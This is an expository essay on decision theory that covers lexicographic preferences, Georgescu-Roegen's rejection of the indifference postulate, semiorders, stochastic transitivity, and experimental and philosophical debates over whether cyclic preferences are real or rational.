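| B | 1,900 | 0 | 1,900 | More food |
| C | 1,300 | 600 | 1,900 | Same food, more butter |
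| D | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 | More food |
| E | 2,500 | 500 | 3,000 | Same butter, more for guests |
| F | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 | Enough food in both, more butter |
| G | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 | Same butter, more for guests |

Her preferences are complete, because the three steps rank any two different bundles. They are also transitive, because if she prefers G to F and F to E, then G is ahead of E on the first count on which the three bundles are not all equal. But she is never indifferent between two different bundles, because bundles that tie on all three counts have the same total and the same amount of butter, and therefore the same amount of margarine.

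The postulate fails when she compares F with bundles that have 2,500 calories of margarine and between 500 and 700 calories of butter. If the butter is below 600 calories, she prefers F. At exactly 600, she prefers the other bundle, because it has as much butter as F and leaves 1,100 calories for guests. Her preference switches at that point without her ever being indifferent between the two.

She can still choose what to buy. Suppose 1,000 calories of margarine cost $1, the same amount of butter costs $2, and she has $3 to spend. She buys 1,000 calories of each, which is the most butter she can afford while getting the 2,000 calories she needs. If the price of margarine rises to $1.20, she buys 1,250 calories of margarine and 750 of butter. The higher price leads her to buy more margarine because she can no longer afford as much butter, and margarine is still the cheaper way to reach 2,000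 calories. Economists call margarine in this case a Giffen good, and the hierarchy of wants gives a simple explanation of why she buys more of it.

Georgescu-Roegen concluded that the indifference postulate is "completely unnecessary for a theory of choice". The example supports him, at least for demand. A ranking of wants can also fit the usual assumption that people like mixtures. McCulloch, in *The Austrian Theory of the Marginal Use and of Ordinal Marginal Utility*, derives preferences over goods from a ranking of sets of wants and from the ways goods satisfy those wants. In each of his examples the preferences are quasi-concave, which means that if two bundles are at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of the two.

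### Why lexicographic preferences have no utility function

A person's preferences are lexicographic if she ranks bundles of goods the way a dictionary orders words. Economists usually credit Gérard Debreu with the proof that no utility function can represent such preferences when goods vary continuously.

Suppose there were such a function *u*. For each amount of butter from 0 to 2,000 calories, take two bundles: one with just enough margarine to bring the total to 2,000 calories, and one with 1,000 calories more margarine. For 500 calories of butter these bundles are D and E, and for 600 they are F and G. She prefers the larger bundle in each pair, but prefers even the smaller bundle with 600 calories of butter to the larger one with 500. Therefore

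*u*(D) < *u*(E) < *u*(F) < *u*(G).

The interval from *u*(D) to *u*(E) does not overlap the interval from *u*(F) to *u*(G), and the same is true for any two different amounts of butter, however close. Every such interval contains a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so each amount of butter has a fraction that no other amount shares. One can number all the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Georg Cantor proved that no such numbering can include every amount between 0 and 2,000. There are too few fractions for all the amounts of butter, so *u* cannot exist.

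The proof fails if butter comes only in whole calories. Suppose she always has fewer than 10,000 calories left over for guests. For bundles that meet her need for food, we then get a utility function by multiplying the butter by 10,000 and adding the surplus, because one more calorie of butter always adds more than any possible surplus. Fishburn (1970) shows in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* that complete and transitive preferences always have a utility function if one can number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on. Since shops sell butter in packs, the impossibility is more of a problem for mathematical models than for descriptions of shoppers.

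In the whole-calorie case she has a utility function but is still never indifferent between two bundles. *Utility* therefore overstates the role of the indifference postulate when it claims that an ophelimity index needs it. This is true even for goods that vary continuously. Suppose a woman gives each loaf and each bottle one point, and adds five points if she has at least three loaves, which is enough to feed her family. One loaf with eight bottles scores 9. If she has two bottles, her score is below 5 with fewer than three loaves and jumps to 10 with exactly three. Her points are a valid index, even though no bundle with two bottles and between two and three loaves scores 9.

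Fishburn gives a necessary and sufficient condition for complete and transitive preferences to have a utility function. It must be possible to make a numbered list of options such that, whenever the person prefers one option to another, some option on the list ranks between the two or level with one of them. He admits that this condition has no simple, intuitive interpretation.

Fishburn's Archimedean condition is easier to judge. Suppose a person prefers X to M, and M to Y. Then some mixture of X with a little Y must still be better than M, and some mixture of Y with a little X must still be worse. Fishburn proves that if the person also prefers more to less, she has a utility function. Also, if X contains more than M and Y contains less, exactly one mixture of X and Y is as good as M. The margarine eater violates the condition. She prefers 2,500 calories of margarine with 600 of butter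 to F, but changes her mind if there is any less butter.

The dispute over the indifference postulate is thus partly about whether tiny changes can reverse a preference. Stahn (2006) argues in *Ordre lexicographique, besoins et préférences dans l'œuvre de Georgescu-Roegen* that the 1954 paper systematically rejected the Archimedean axiom but did not carry the argument through. Stahn thinks lattice theory, then a developing branch of mathematics, could have strengthened the argument.

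### Trades and refusals to trade

Everyday behaviour suggests that most people do not rank their wants so strictly. Someone who put safety before money would buy every available safety feature for her car and would never drive across town to save $10. If safety were instead like food, and people turned to other wants once they were safe enough, they would pay nothing for any further safety. Many car buyers instead pay for some features and decline others that cost too much for the protection they give, as one would expect if they trade safety against money.

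Strict priority is more plausible for people who can barely feed themselves. *Utility* argues that demand is easiest to predict in a poor economy because basic wants are irreducible and rather inflexible.

People may also refuse to accept substitutes for things they do not normally buy. Economists often estimate the value of a wetland or a rare species by asking people how much they would pay to preserve it. Ecological economists, who study the economy as part of the natural world, have objected that some people will not trade nature for money at all. Suppose a woman earns $40,000, needs $25,000 to live on, and puts preserving any wetland before every other use of the remaining $15,000. She would pay $15,000 to save a wetland of any size, so her answer depends only on her spare income. And because no sum would compensate her for losing the wetland, economists cannot weigh her loss against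 a developer's profits.

If many people have lexicographic preferences, adding up what respondents would pay does not measure what they would lose. But a refusal to name a price is weak evidence of such preferences, because the respondent may distrust the survey or think that the developer should pay.

She may also object to the transaction itself. *Utility* argues that people choose between pairs, each made up of a bundle of goods and the action they would take to get it. In his autobiographical essay, Georgescu-Roegen notes that a person can get a dollar by working for it, begging for it or taking it from a cash register, and that society judges these actions differently. A woman might refuse money for the destruction of a wetland because she thinks selling it is wrong, yet happily skip a visit there to save on petrol. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to change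 how the money is offered and see whether she still refuses.

### Small gains in the most important want

Under strict priority, the smallest gain in the most important want outweighs any gain in the others. The margarine eater prefers 2,000 calories of margarine to 1,999 calories of butter. She gives up all her butter to gain one calorie, the amount in about a seventh of a gram of butter.

Georgescu-Roegen's later philosophy makes a lexicographic ordering hard to accept as a description of anyone. Couix (2018), in *From Methodology to Practice (and Back)*, explains Georgescu-Roegen's distinction between concepts with exact boundaries, such as "square", and "dialectical" concepts, which overlap with their opposites. Wants are dialectical because each shades into others, and Georgescu-Roegen complained that representing them by a single number, utility, hides this. A lexicographic ordering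 hides it too, because it requires an exact number of calories at which the want for food ends. The margarine eater is therefore more convincing as proof that consistent choice does not require indifference than as a model of how people eat.

One way to make her more realistic is to give calories a large but finite weight, so that each missing calorie counts for as much as, say, 50 calories of butter. The resulting utility function is continuous and agrees with her original ordering except when the difference in food is small compared with the difference in butter, which is where strict priority is least plausible. But some amount of butter now exactly makes up for a small loss of food, so the two are substitutable again.

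Another way is to let her choose by taste whenever two bundles differ by less than 100 calories. Suppose she can choose between 2,000 calories with no butter, 1,940 calories of which 500 are butter, and 1,880 calories of which 1,000 are butter. She prefers the second bundle to the first and the third to the second, because each time she gives up only 60 calories and gets more butter. But she prefers the first to the third, because the first has 120 more calories, so her preferences are cyclic.

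## Imperfect discrimination and tests of transitivity in people

The margarine eater has cyclic preferences if she ignores small differences in food. People often ignore small differences because they cannot perceive them. Georgescu-Roegen included this limit in consumer theory in 1936, and psychologists later used it to produce cycles in the laboratory. But people who cannot perceive differences clearly also waver between options, which can make their preferences look cyclic.

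### The psychological threshold

Someone who lifts two nearly equal weights will sometimes pick the lighter one as the heavier. Georgescu-Roegen knew of this from psychological work published in 1892, and he argued that people make the same mistakes when they compare satisfactions. He replaced the statement that a consumer prefers X to Y with the probability *p*(X, Y) that she picks X when repeatedly offered the two. For example, she may always take three bottles of wine over one loaf, but take two bottles over the loaf 80 per cent of the time and a bottle and a half only half the time. The range in which she wavers is her psychological threshold. According to Lenfant's *Probabilising the consumer* (2018), this was the first serious use of the idea in economics.

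Experience narrows the threshold. Oliveira and Portella explain that the longer a person has known a good, the less likely they are to make an "error of perception", though the chance never reaches zero. Georgescu-Roegen inferred that a salesman has little influence over purchases of everyday goods, because people already know how much they like them.

He also distinguished between what people sense and what they can measure. No one can taste the difference between 500 and 501 grams of bread, but a shopper can read the label. In a 1958 article, he therefore assumed that a person always takes a bundle that has more of at least one good and no less of any other, however small the difference. On this view, the threshold matters only when a person must give up some of one good to get more of another.

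In 1936 Georgescu-Roegen thought that these probabilities would turn the demand curve into a "penumbra", with a range of likely purchases at each price. By 1958 he had changed his mind, because a shopper with a budget chooses from many bundles at once, and her choices between pairs do not determine how often she would buy each bundle. He concluded that economists have to observe purchases to learn average demand.

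### Cups of coffee and semiorders

Ordinary utility theory assumes that people can perceive any difference in utility. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption and studied indifference that is not transitive. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, repeats Luce's best-known example, which is a finer version of the lumps-of-sugar example. A drinker prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. She is offered 401 cups, the first with one cube and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. If a cube weighs 4 grams, neighbouring cups differ by 0.04 grams of sugar, too little for anyone to taste. She is therefore indifferent between each cup and the next, but she prefers the first cup to the last.

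Luce called preferences of this kind a **semiorder**. In the definition that Suzuki takes from Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes, strict preferences form a semiorder if they meet three conditions for any options W, X, Y and Z:

- The person does not prefer any option to itself.
- If she prefers W to X and Y to Z, she also prefers W to Z or Y to X.
- If she prefers W to X and X to Y, she also prefers W to Z or Z to Y.

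Scott and Suppes proved that, for a finite number of options, these conditions hold exactly when there is a utility function *u* and a fixed threshold δ such that she prefers X to Y whenever

*u*(X) > *u*(Y) + δ.

The third condition follows from the threshold. If W is more than one threshold above X, and X is more than one threshold above Y, then W is more than two thresholds above Y, so no Z can be within one threshold of both W and Y.

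Strict preferences in a semiorder never form a cycle, because each step up a chain of preferences raises utility by more than δ. A threshold alone therefore cannot produce such a cycle, but adding a second criterion can, as with the drinker who takes less sugar whenever she cannot taste the difference. Whether anyone can exploit intransitive indifference by itself is a separate question that comes up again with incomplete preferences.

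*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes the standard model of choice as an idealisation in which the just-noticeable difference is zero, and adds that the utility function is almost unique when this difference is positive. If the drinker notices any difference of more than a gram, there are about four noticeable steps between 4 and 8 grams of sugar and about sixteen between 4 and 20, so the second change is about four times as large as the first. In 1881, Edgeworth proposed the just perceivable increment of pleasure as the unit of utility. But this scale is based on the number of differences a person can detect, and she may not care equally about all of them.

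### Transitivity for people who waver

If people sometimes choose A and sometimes B, a single inconsistent choice does not show that their preferences are intransitive. Theorists therefore define transitivity in terms of how often a person makes each choice. If she chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, transitivity requires her to choose A over C at least half the time.

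- **Weak stochastic transitivity** requires that she choose A over C at least half the time.
- **Moderate stochastic transitivity** requires that she choose A over C at least as often as the less frequent of the other two choices.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity** requires that she choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of the two.

If a person chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires them to choose A over C at least 50 per cent of the time, the moderate form at least 70 per cent and the strong form at least 80 per cent.

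Many sensible people violate the strong form. The person choosing between Austin and Boston may always take the free trip to Boston over the same trip for a dollar, but take the one-dollar trip over Austin only half the time. The strong form then requires her to take the free trip over Austin every time, even if saving a dollar doesn't resolve her doubts about which city she prefers. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) identifies a robust class of cases in which the strong form fails and the moderate form holds, and shows that models with moderate transitivity predict new choices considerably better than models with only the weak form.

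Georgescu-Roegen's 1958 article includes a similar condition. If a person chooses A over B and B over C with the same probability of at least one half, she chooses A over C with at least that probability. As Lenfant explains, the article has two concepts of indifference. The broader one includes every pair over which the person wavers, and it is not transitive. The narrower one, which includes only pairs between which she splits her choices evenly, is transitive. One can number its classes in order of preference, so imperfect perception is compatible with an ophelimity index.

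All these conditions assume that a person has one underlying ranking and perceives it imperfectly. But she may instead have a clear ranking at every moment, and that ranking may change over time. In the basic version of this **random-preference model**, which the economist Jacob Marschak studied in the 1950s, each possible ranking has some probability of being the one she uses.

Suppose a man chooses his lunch from soup, curry and salad. On cold days he ranks them in that order. On days when he is very hungry he ranks curry first, salad second and soup third, and on warm days he ranks salad first, soup second and curry third. The three kinds of day are equally common. If someone offers him two of the dishes each day, he chooses soup over curry, curry over salad, and salad over soup, each two times in three. His choices violate even weak stochastic transitivity, although his preferences are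 transitive each day.

The random-preference model still rules some patterns out. A transitive ranking of three options can agree with one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", but never with all three or none. For any mixture of rankings, therefore,

1 ≤ *p*(A, B) + *p*(B, C) + *p*(C, A) ≤ 2.

For the man's lunches, the three choice frequencies around the cycle add up to exactly 2. If he had chosen in the direction of the cycle 80 per cent of the time on each pair, the sum would have been 2.4, and no mixture of transitive rankings could have explained his choices. Georgescu-Roegen derived the same inequality from his own axioms in 1958.

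Simple mistakes also produce apparent cycles. Suppose a woman always ranks A above B and B above C, but chooses wrongly one time in five. If she compares each pair once, her three answers will form a cycle 16 per cent of the time. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time.

### Marriage partners, concerts and crimes

The mathematician Kenneth May and the economist Andreas Papandreou, later prime minister of Greece, presented the first two experiments on transitivity at the same meeting in Chicago in 1952. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, describes both. May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time, without letting them say that they were indifferent. The partners differed in three respects:

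| | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | X | Y | Z |
| Beauty | Y | Z | X |
| Wealth | Z | X | Y |

Seventeen students, or 27 per cent, chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. May thought they had chosen whichever partner was better in two of the three respects. With these three partners, that rule always produces a cycle, for the same reason that a majority vote among three people can.

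Coin-tossing would produce about as many cycles, but half of them would go the other way. The common direction of the cycles is good evidence that the students were not answering at random, but it does not show that any student had cyclic preferences. Each row of the table is a transitive ranking, and together the rows have the same pattern as the man's lunches. If each student judged each pair by one quality, picked at random for that pair, about 18 of the 62 would produce May's cycle and two or three would produce the reverse. May's result is close to that, and because he asked each question only once, we cannot tell from his data whether a student counted qualities or judged each pair by a quality picked at random.

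Papandreou had eighteen students choose repeatedly, at six sittings, between bundles of four tickets, such as three to a basketball game and one to the symphony, or two to each. He tested half of strong stochastic transitivity: a student who tends to prefer X to Y and Y to Z should choose X over Z at least as often as Y over Z. Of 810 sets of three bundles, at least 704 were compatible with this condition and at most 101 were not. Papandreou called this overwhelming support, although he did not know the statistical properties of his test. The test was also easy to pass, because the three bundles in each set differed only in how many of the four tickets were for one event, so a student who liked basketball more than music had an obvious ranking.

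In a study published in 1957, the sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of thirteen, and asked them again two months later. He counted 341 intransitive patterns the first time and 336 the second, and only three students had none. But more than 90 per cent of the first patterns did not recur, and the rest involved crimes that the students had rated as almost equally serious. Rose concluded that true intransitivity was very rare, if it existed at all.

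His reasoning is sound, since a person with a stable cyclic preference should produce the same cycle twice. But his students were judging crimes and had nothing to gain or lose. Georgescu-Roegen had already dismissed an experiment with imaginary hats and shoes because it did not involve actual choices, and the same complaint applies to all three studies.

### Tversky's gambles

By the late 1960s, several more experiments had failed to find significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity. The psychologist Amos Tversky thought that experimenters could produce violations if they chose the right options. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he used a rule he called a **lexicographic semiorder**, under which a person decides by the most important attribute unless the options differ only slightly on it, and otherwise decides by the next. The coffee drinker and the revised margarine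 eater both follow this rule.

He made five gambles, each with a prize and a chance of winning it. Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. The last column of the table shows how often one student chose each gamble over the one below it.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings | Chosen over the next |
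|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 | 75% |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 | 85% |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 | 80% |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 | 85% |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 | |

The student therefore usually took the larger prize when he chose between neighbouring gambles. But when he chose between A and E, where the difference in the chances was obvious, he took A only 15 per cent of the time.

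Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices suggested this pattern. They returned once a week for five weeks and compared each pair of gambles twenty times in all. At the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and Tversky judged five of the violations statistically significant. When he explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

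The cycles depended on the size of the differences. Tversky gave three sets of gambles to another 36 students, and 13 of them showed the pattern with the original set. Only six did when he doubled the differences in the chances of winning, and eight did when he reduced the differences in the prizes.

In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again picked the students who seemed to follow his rule, 15 this time. He estimated how large a difference in ability each of them ignored and chose the gaps in ability between their applicants to match. Of the sets of three applicants, 31 per cent produced a cycle, compared with the 20 per cent he would have expected from the closest transitive pattern. One student, shown his own cycles, said he must have made a mistake, but when he heard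 the rule he called it a reasonable way to choose.

Tversky's explanation also covers May's experiment. A person can give each option an overall score and choose the higher one, which never produces a cycle. Or she can compare the options one attribute at a time and add up the advantages. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, the second method guarantees transitive choices only if an advantage twice as large counts twice as much. May's majority rule breaks this condition because every advantage counts as one vote, whatever its size. Tversky expected people to use the second method when they see the options one attribute at a time. For example, voters may use it when candidates debate one issue at a time, but not when each candidate presents a whole programme.

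### Cycles or changing rankings

Tversky selected his students, so six out of eight is not an estimate of how common reliable cycles are. The selection does not invalidate his test, because he wanted to show that such cycles can occur. His statistics also exaggerated the violations. To measure how badly a student's choices fitted a transitive ranking, he replaced the frequencies that broke it with one half, but he did not always start from the ranking that fitted best.

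The student with the largest misfit chose B over C 65 per cent of the time, C over D 70 per cent and D over E 85 per cent, and Tversky counted all three as violations. Yet the ranking D, E, B, C, A conflicts with only one of this student's ten frequencies, the 70 per cent for C over D. The student chose C in 14 of those 20 trials, and a fair coin tossed 20 times gives at least 14 heads about 6 per cent of the time. In 1985 the mathematical psychologists Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne redid the analysis with a better test and found a significant violation in only one of the eight students.

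Tversky also claimed that inconsistency alone cannot explain a violation of weak stochastic transitivity. But it can if a person's ranking changes, as the example of the man's lunches shows. In 2011 a group of mathematical psychologists used the random-preference model to re-examine data from Tversky's study and more than twenty other studies of people and animals. They found that mixtures of transitive rankings could explain the results of many studies designed to produce cycles. In their own experiment with similar gambles, nearly all the participants' choices fitted such mixtures. Later work in the same programme allowed for indifference, and the choices still fitted transitive rankings with ties.

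A mixture of rankings cannot explain every pattern of choice. With three options, if we draw the three choice probabilities at random, two thirds of the results satisfy the inequality for random preferences, whereas three quarters satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. The random-preference model is therefore the harder of the two to satisfy, and Tversky's data are some evidence against it. For each of the six students whose choices looked cyclic, at least one set of three gambles gives a sum above the limit of 2, and the largest sum is 2.35. With only twenty choices per pair, however, a sum of 2.35 or more would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time even if the true value were 2, and each student had ten sets of three gambles in which it might happen.

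The psychologist Michael Birnbaum raised a better objection, that cycles can also go undetected in choice frequencies. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A in half her sessions, and has the reverse preferences in the other half. Across all sessions, she chooses each option in every pair half the time, which satisfies every condition above, yet her preferences are cyclic in every session. To detect the cycles, an experimenter has to check whether the same pattern of answers recurs within a session, as Rose did in his study of crimes. When Birnbaum and his student Roman Gutierrez repeated Tversky's experiment with new participants and used this kind of test, they found few people who kept to the predicted cycle.

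### Preference reversals

Another line of evidence compares choices with prices. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave people pairs of bets such as these:

- **Safe bet:** a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1.
- **Long shot:** an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50.

Both bets pay about $3.85 on average. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers using their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

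The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that weak incentives or confusion had caused these preference reversals, and set out to discredit them as a problem for economics. Their 1979 experiments instead reproduced the reversals. People who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56 per cent of the time when nothing was at stake, and 70 per cent of the time when the bets were real. People who chose the long shot priced the safe bet higher only 11 to 13 per cent of the time. Random mistakes would not produce such a large difference between the two groups.

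A reversal looks like a cycle, but the person may just have named the wrong price. Suppose a man prefers the safe bet to the long shot, but says that the long shot is worth $7 to him and the safe bet $4. If each bet is exactly as good to him as its price, he prefers the safe bet to the long shot, is indifferent between the long shot and $7, prefers $7 to $4, and is indifferent between $4 and the safe bet. His prices may be wrong, however, because people setting a price may focus on the size of the prize and think less about the chance of winning than they do when they choose.

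Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two explanations in 1990 by adding a third option, a sum of money between the two prices, say $5. If the man's preferences are cyclic, he will take the long shot over $5 and $5 over the safe bet, but still take the safe bet over the long shot. If he has overpriced the long shot, he will take $5 over it, although he said it was worth $7. Only about 10 per cent of the reversals were cyclic choices, while overpricing of the long shot alone explained about two thirds. Preference reversals are therefore weak evidence against transitivity, though they are strong evidence that the way a question is put affects the answer.

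### A price for inconsistent shopping

Outside the laboratory, economists can check whether people's purchases satisfy the axioms of revealed preference. Violations vary in severity, so in 2011 Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed measuring that severity by how much money a trader could extract from the consumer.

Suppose that bread costs $1 and wine $2 in one week, and a man buys two loaves and four bottles for $10. The next week the prices are swapped, and he buys four loaves and two bottles, again for $10. In each week he could have bought the other week's bundle for $8. A trader who did so would spend $16 on the same goods that cost the man $20. The **money-pump index** is the trader's gain divided by the man's spending, here $4 out of $20, or 20 per cent.

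In general, if a shopper buys bundles *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, … *x*<sub>n</sub> at prices *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, … *p*<sub>n</sub>, and could have afforded the next bundle each time (and the first bundle the last time), the index is

[*p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>3</sub>) + … + *p*<sub>n</sub>(*x*<sub>n</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>)] / [*p*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub>].

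The woman who bought bread, wine and cheese in a cycle has an index of zero, because each bundle she passed over in the cycle cost exactly as much as the one she bought.

Echenique, Lee and Shum applied the index to two years of supermarket food purchases by 494 American households. About four fifths of the households violated the axioms at least once, but the typical index was only about 6 per cent of spending on the purchases involved.

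Even this figure may not measure irrationality. The axioms assume one person with stable tastes, but a household may buy more soup in winter, stock up during a sale, or send a different member to the shop. The result is best read as showing that most households' purchases formally violate the axioms, usually by a small amount.

### How common cycles are and whether losses remove them

The best recent evidence that some cycles are real comes from how long people take to choose. People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so response times provide information about preferences that choices alone do not. In a 2022 working paper, the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Michele Garagnani combined response times with choice frequencies to separate preferences from noise, without assuming any particular form for either. In two datasets, 19 and 14 per cent of the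 cycles for which their method could identify the preferences were real, in the sense that no random-utility model could explain them.

These are percentages of cycles, and the share of people with cyclic preferences could be larger or smaller. Still, they agree with Rose's finding that most cycles do not recur and with the finding that only a tenth of preference reversals are cycles of choice. Most apparent cycles are therefore noise, changes of mind or effects of the question. A minority are real, and they are easiest to produce when the options differ in several ways, one of them hard to see. These real cycles refute the claim that everyone's preferences are always transitive, but transitivity remains a good approximation for most choices.

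In 1990 the economists Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made people lose money on their preference reversals by trading with them. If a man prices the long shot at $7 and the safe bet at $4 but prefers the safe bet, the experimenter sells him the long shot for $7, exchanges it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $4. The man has agreed to every trade and is $3 poorer. After about three such rounds, the reversals had all but disappeared.

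In an earlier experiment from 1985, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien also traded against people's reversals. The amounts at stake shrank, but reversals were about as frequent as before. Participants seem to have learned to name prices closer together, but not in the right order.

Neither experiment shows that losing money eliminates cyclic preferences. Since most reversals come from overpricing the long shot, a person can stop the losses by lowering that price without changing their choices between bets. Tversky's students might have been harder to teach, because they thought their way of choosing was reasonable and did not notice the cycles. The participants in the trading experiments also had unusually good conditions for learning, because they repeated the same trades within minutes and could see their losses. A household that overspends on groceries gets no such feedback, because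 the loss is spread over months and nobody points out that the same food would have cost less in different weeks.

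## Arguments that intransitive preferences can be rational

Tversky's students had not noticed their cycles, but several philosophers and economists have described people who know their preferences are cyclic and still seem to have made no mistake.

### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting or leave it alone, but he can never turn it down. Each time he turns it up, he gets $10,000. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but he can between settings that are far enough apart.

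Going from setting 0 to 1 earns him $10,000 and causes no discomfort he can notice, so he prefers 1 to 0. For the same reason he prefers 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000. At 1,000, however, he is in so much pain that he would return all $10 million to turn the device off, as White (2017) explains. He therefore prefers 0 to 1,000, which completes a cycle.

Quinn thought that rationality should serve a person's preferences, so he accepted the man's preferences and proposed that he pick a reasonable stopping point in advance and stop there, even though he will then prefer to go one setting further. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Others have argued that if his preferences really are cyclic, he should go all the way to 1,000, since stopping at any earlier setting would be worse for him than taking one more step. That is poor advice, because he would give up everything he has earned to get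 away from that setting.

A common reply is that the man has overlooked a best stopping point. If each setting felt the same as the next, 0 would feel the same as 1,000. So some steps must change how he feels, even if he cannot detect the change by comparing adjacent settings. Suppose that being at setting *n* is as bad for him as losing 20*n*² dollars. Going from 249 to 250 then adds pain worth $9,980, slightly less than the $10,000 he receives for each step, and going from 250 to 251 adds pain worth $10,020. He does best to stop at 250, where he is $1.25 million better off than at the start. He could find roughly the right place by comparing distant settings. Going from 150 to 250 earns him $1 million and adds pain worth $800,000, while going from 250 to 350 earns him another $1 million but adds pain worth $1.2 million.

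The man may answer that he cares only about pain he can notice. But he can sometimes detect a difference between two neighbouring settings by comparing each with a third. For example, he may be unable to tell 250 from 200 but able to tell 251 from 200.

The claim that he ought to stop at one exact setting is harder to believe. The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do* (2009) reports a talk by philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum on his paper with Diana Raffman, which approaches the puzzle through vagueness and plans. The man wants to be rich and also to live without serious pain, and "serious pain" has no sharp boundary. A thousand steps ruin his life, although no single step does. On this view, many stopping points are acceptable and none is best, so he has to judge his weekly choices together. This fits the case better than an exact optimum does, but it also means his preferences between neighbouring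 settings are a bad guide to what he should do.

### Short agony and long discomfort

The self-torturer's cycle depends on differences too small to feel, but Stuart Rachels (1998) and Larry Temkin constructed cycles in which a person could feel every difference. Their arguments are about which outcome is better, regardless of what anyone prefers. But if we should prefer the better of two outcomes, a cycle in which each outcome is better than the one before would make cyclic preferences rational.

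Rachels starts with a year of excruciating agony, A. The next experience, B, is 100 years of slightly less intense pain, and C is 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense again. The series continues to Z, which is 10<sup>50</sup> years of mild pain. Each experience seems worse than the one before, because lasting a hundred times as long outweighs being slightly less intense. Yet Z seems better than A. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, sets out the three claims behind such spectrum arguments:

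- Any unpleasant experience is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer.
- Unpleasant experiences range from extreme pain to very mild discomfort, in steps that people can distinguish.
- Very mild discomfort for any length of time is better than extreme pain for a significant time.

The economist Ken Binmore and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve objected that the series might never reach mild discomfort, as in Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. If agony has an intensity of 10 and mild discomfort 1, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, the intensities are 10, 9.1, 8.29 and so on, never reaching 1. Carlson replies that the steps can all be the same size. With steps of 0.1, the series reaches mild discomfort after 90 steps. He adds that people can probably distinguish only finitely many intensities. The reply succeeds, so anyone who wants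 to keep transitivity has to reject one of the three claims.

Temkin explains the cycle by saying that different factors matter in different comparisons. We compare two pains of almost equal intensity by how long they last, but duration no longer matters when one is agony and the other a hangnail. Similarly, in an example discussed in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Rethinking the Good*, it seems worse for fifty people to have a severe psychosis than for almost any number to have a slight cold. Temkin accepts that transitivity would be plausible if the value of each outcome depended only on the outcome itself. On his alternative view, how good an outcome is may depend on what we compare it with. According to the review, he claims only that we might have to give up transitivity.

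John Broome holds in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that "better than" is transitive by its logic, as all comparatives are. Someone who says that Ann is taller than Bob, Bob taller than Carl, and Carl taller than Ann has misused the word "taller", not discovered a strange fact about heights. Temkin replies that even if one sense of "better than" is transitive by definition, another sense, which concerns what we have most reason to prefer, need not be. This reply is fair, because we cannot work out what we should prefer from a rule about words.

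Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, therefore argues against the cycles without assuming transitivity. He uses a series in which the duration only doubles at each step, so that Z lasts 2<sup>25</sup> years, or about 34 million. He adds to every life enough ecstasy to make A, with its year of agony, neither good nor bad overall, and supposes that three years would be enough. By the same reasoning as before, each life is worse than the last, and some of them, such as D with eight years of severe pain, are clearly bad.

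He then needs only the principle that anything worse than something bad is also bad. If D is bad and E is worse, then E is bad, and so on to Z. But A is supposed to be worse than Z, so A must be bad too, although he chose the amount of ecstasy to make A neutral.

Temkin could resist this argument, because he doubts that this kind of principle holds for every adjective. If we keep adding hairs to a man's head while making them slightly less evenly spread, each change seems to make him hairier, but he may end up with a large bald spot, and so not hairy at all. Nebel answers that if extra hair can make up for a bald spot when we compare two heads, it should also count when we decide whether one head is hairy. He adds that it seems impossible to want one outcome, prefer a second to it, and not want the second. His argument makes cycles of betterness much harder to defend, because a defender must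 now say either that something worse than a bad life need not be bad or that no life is good or bad.

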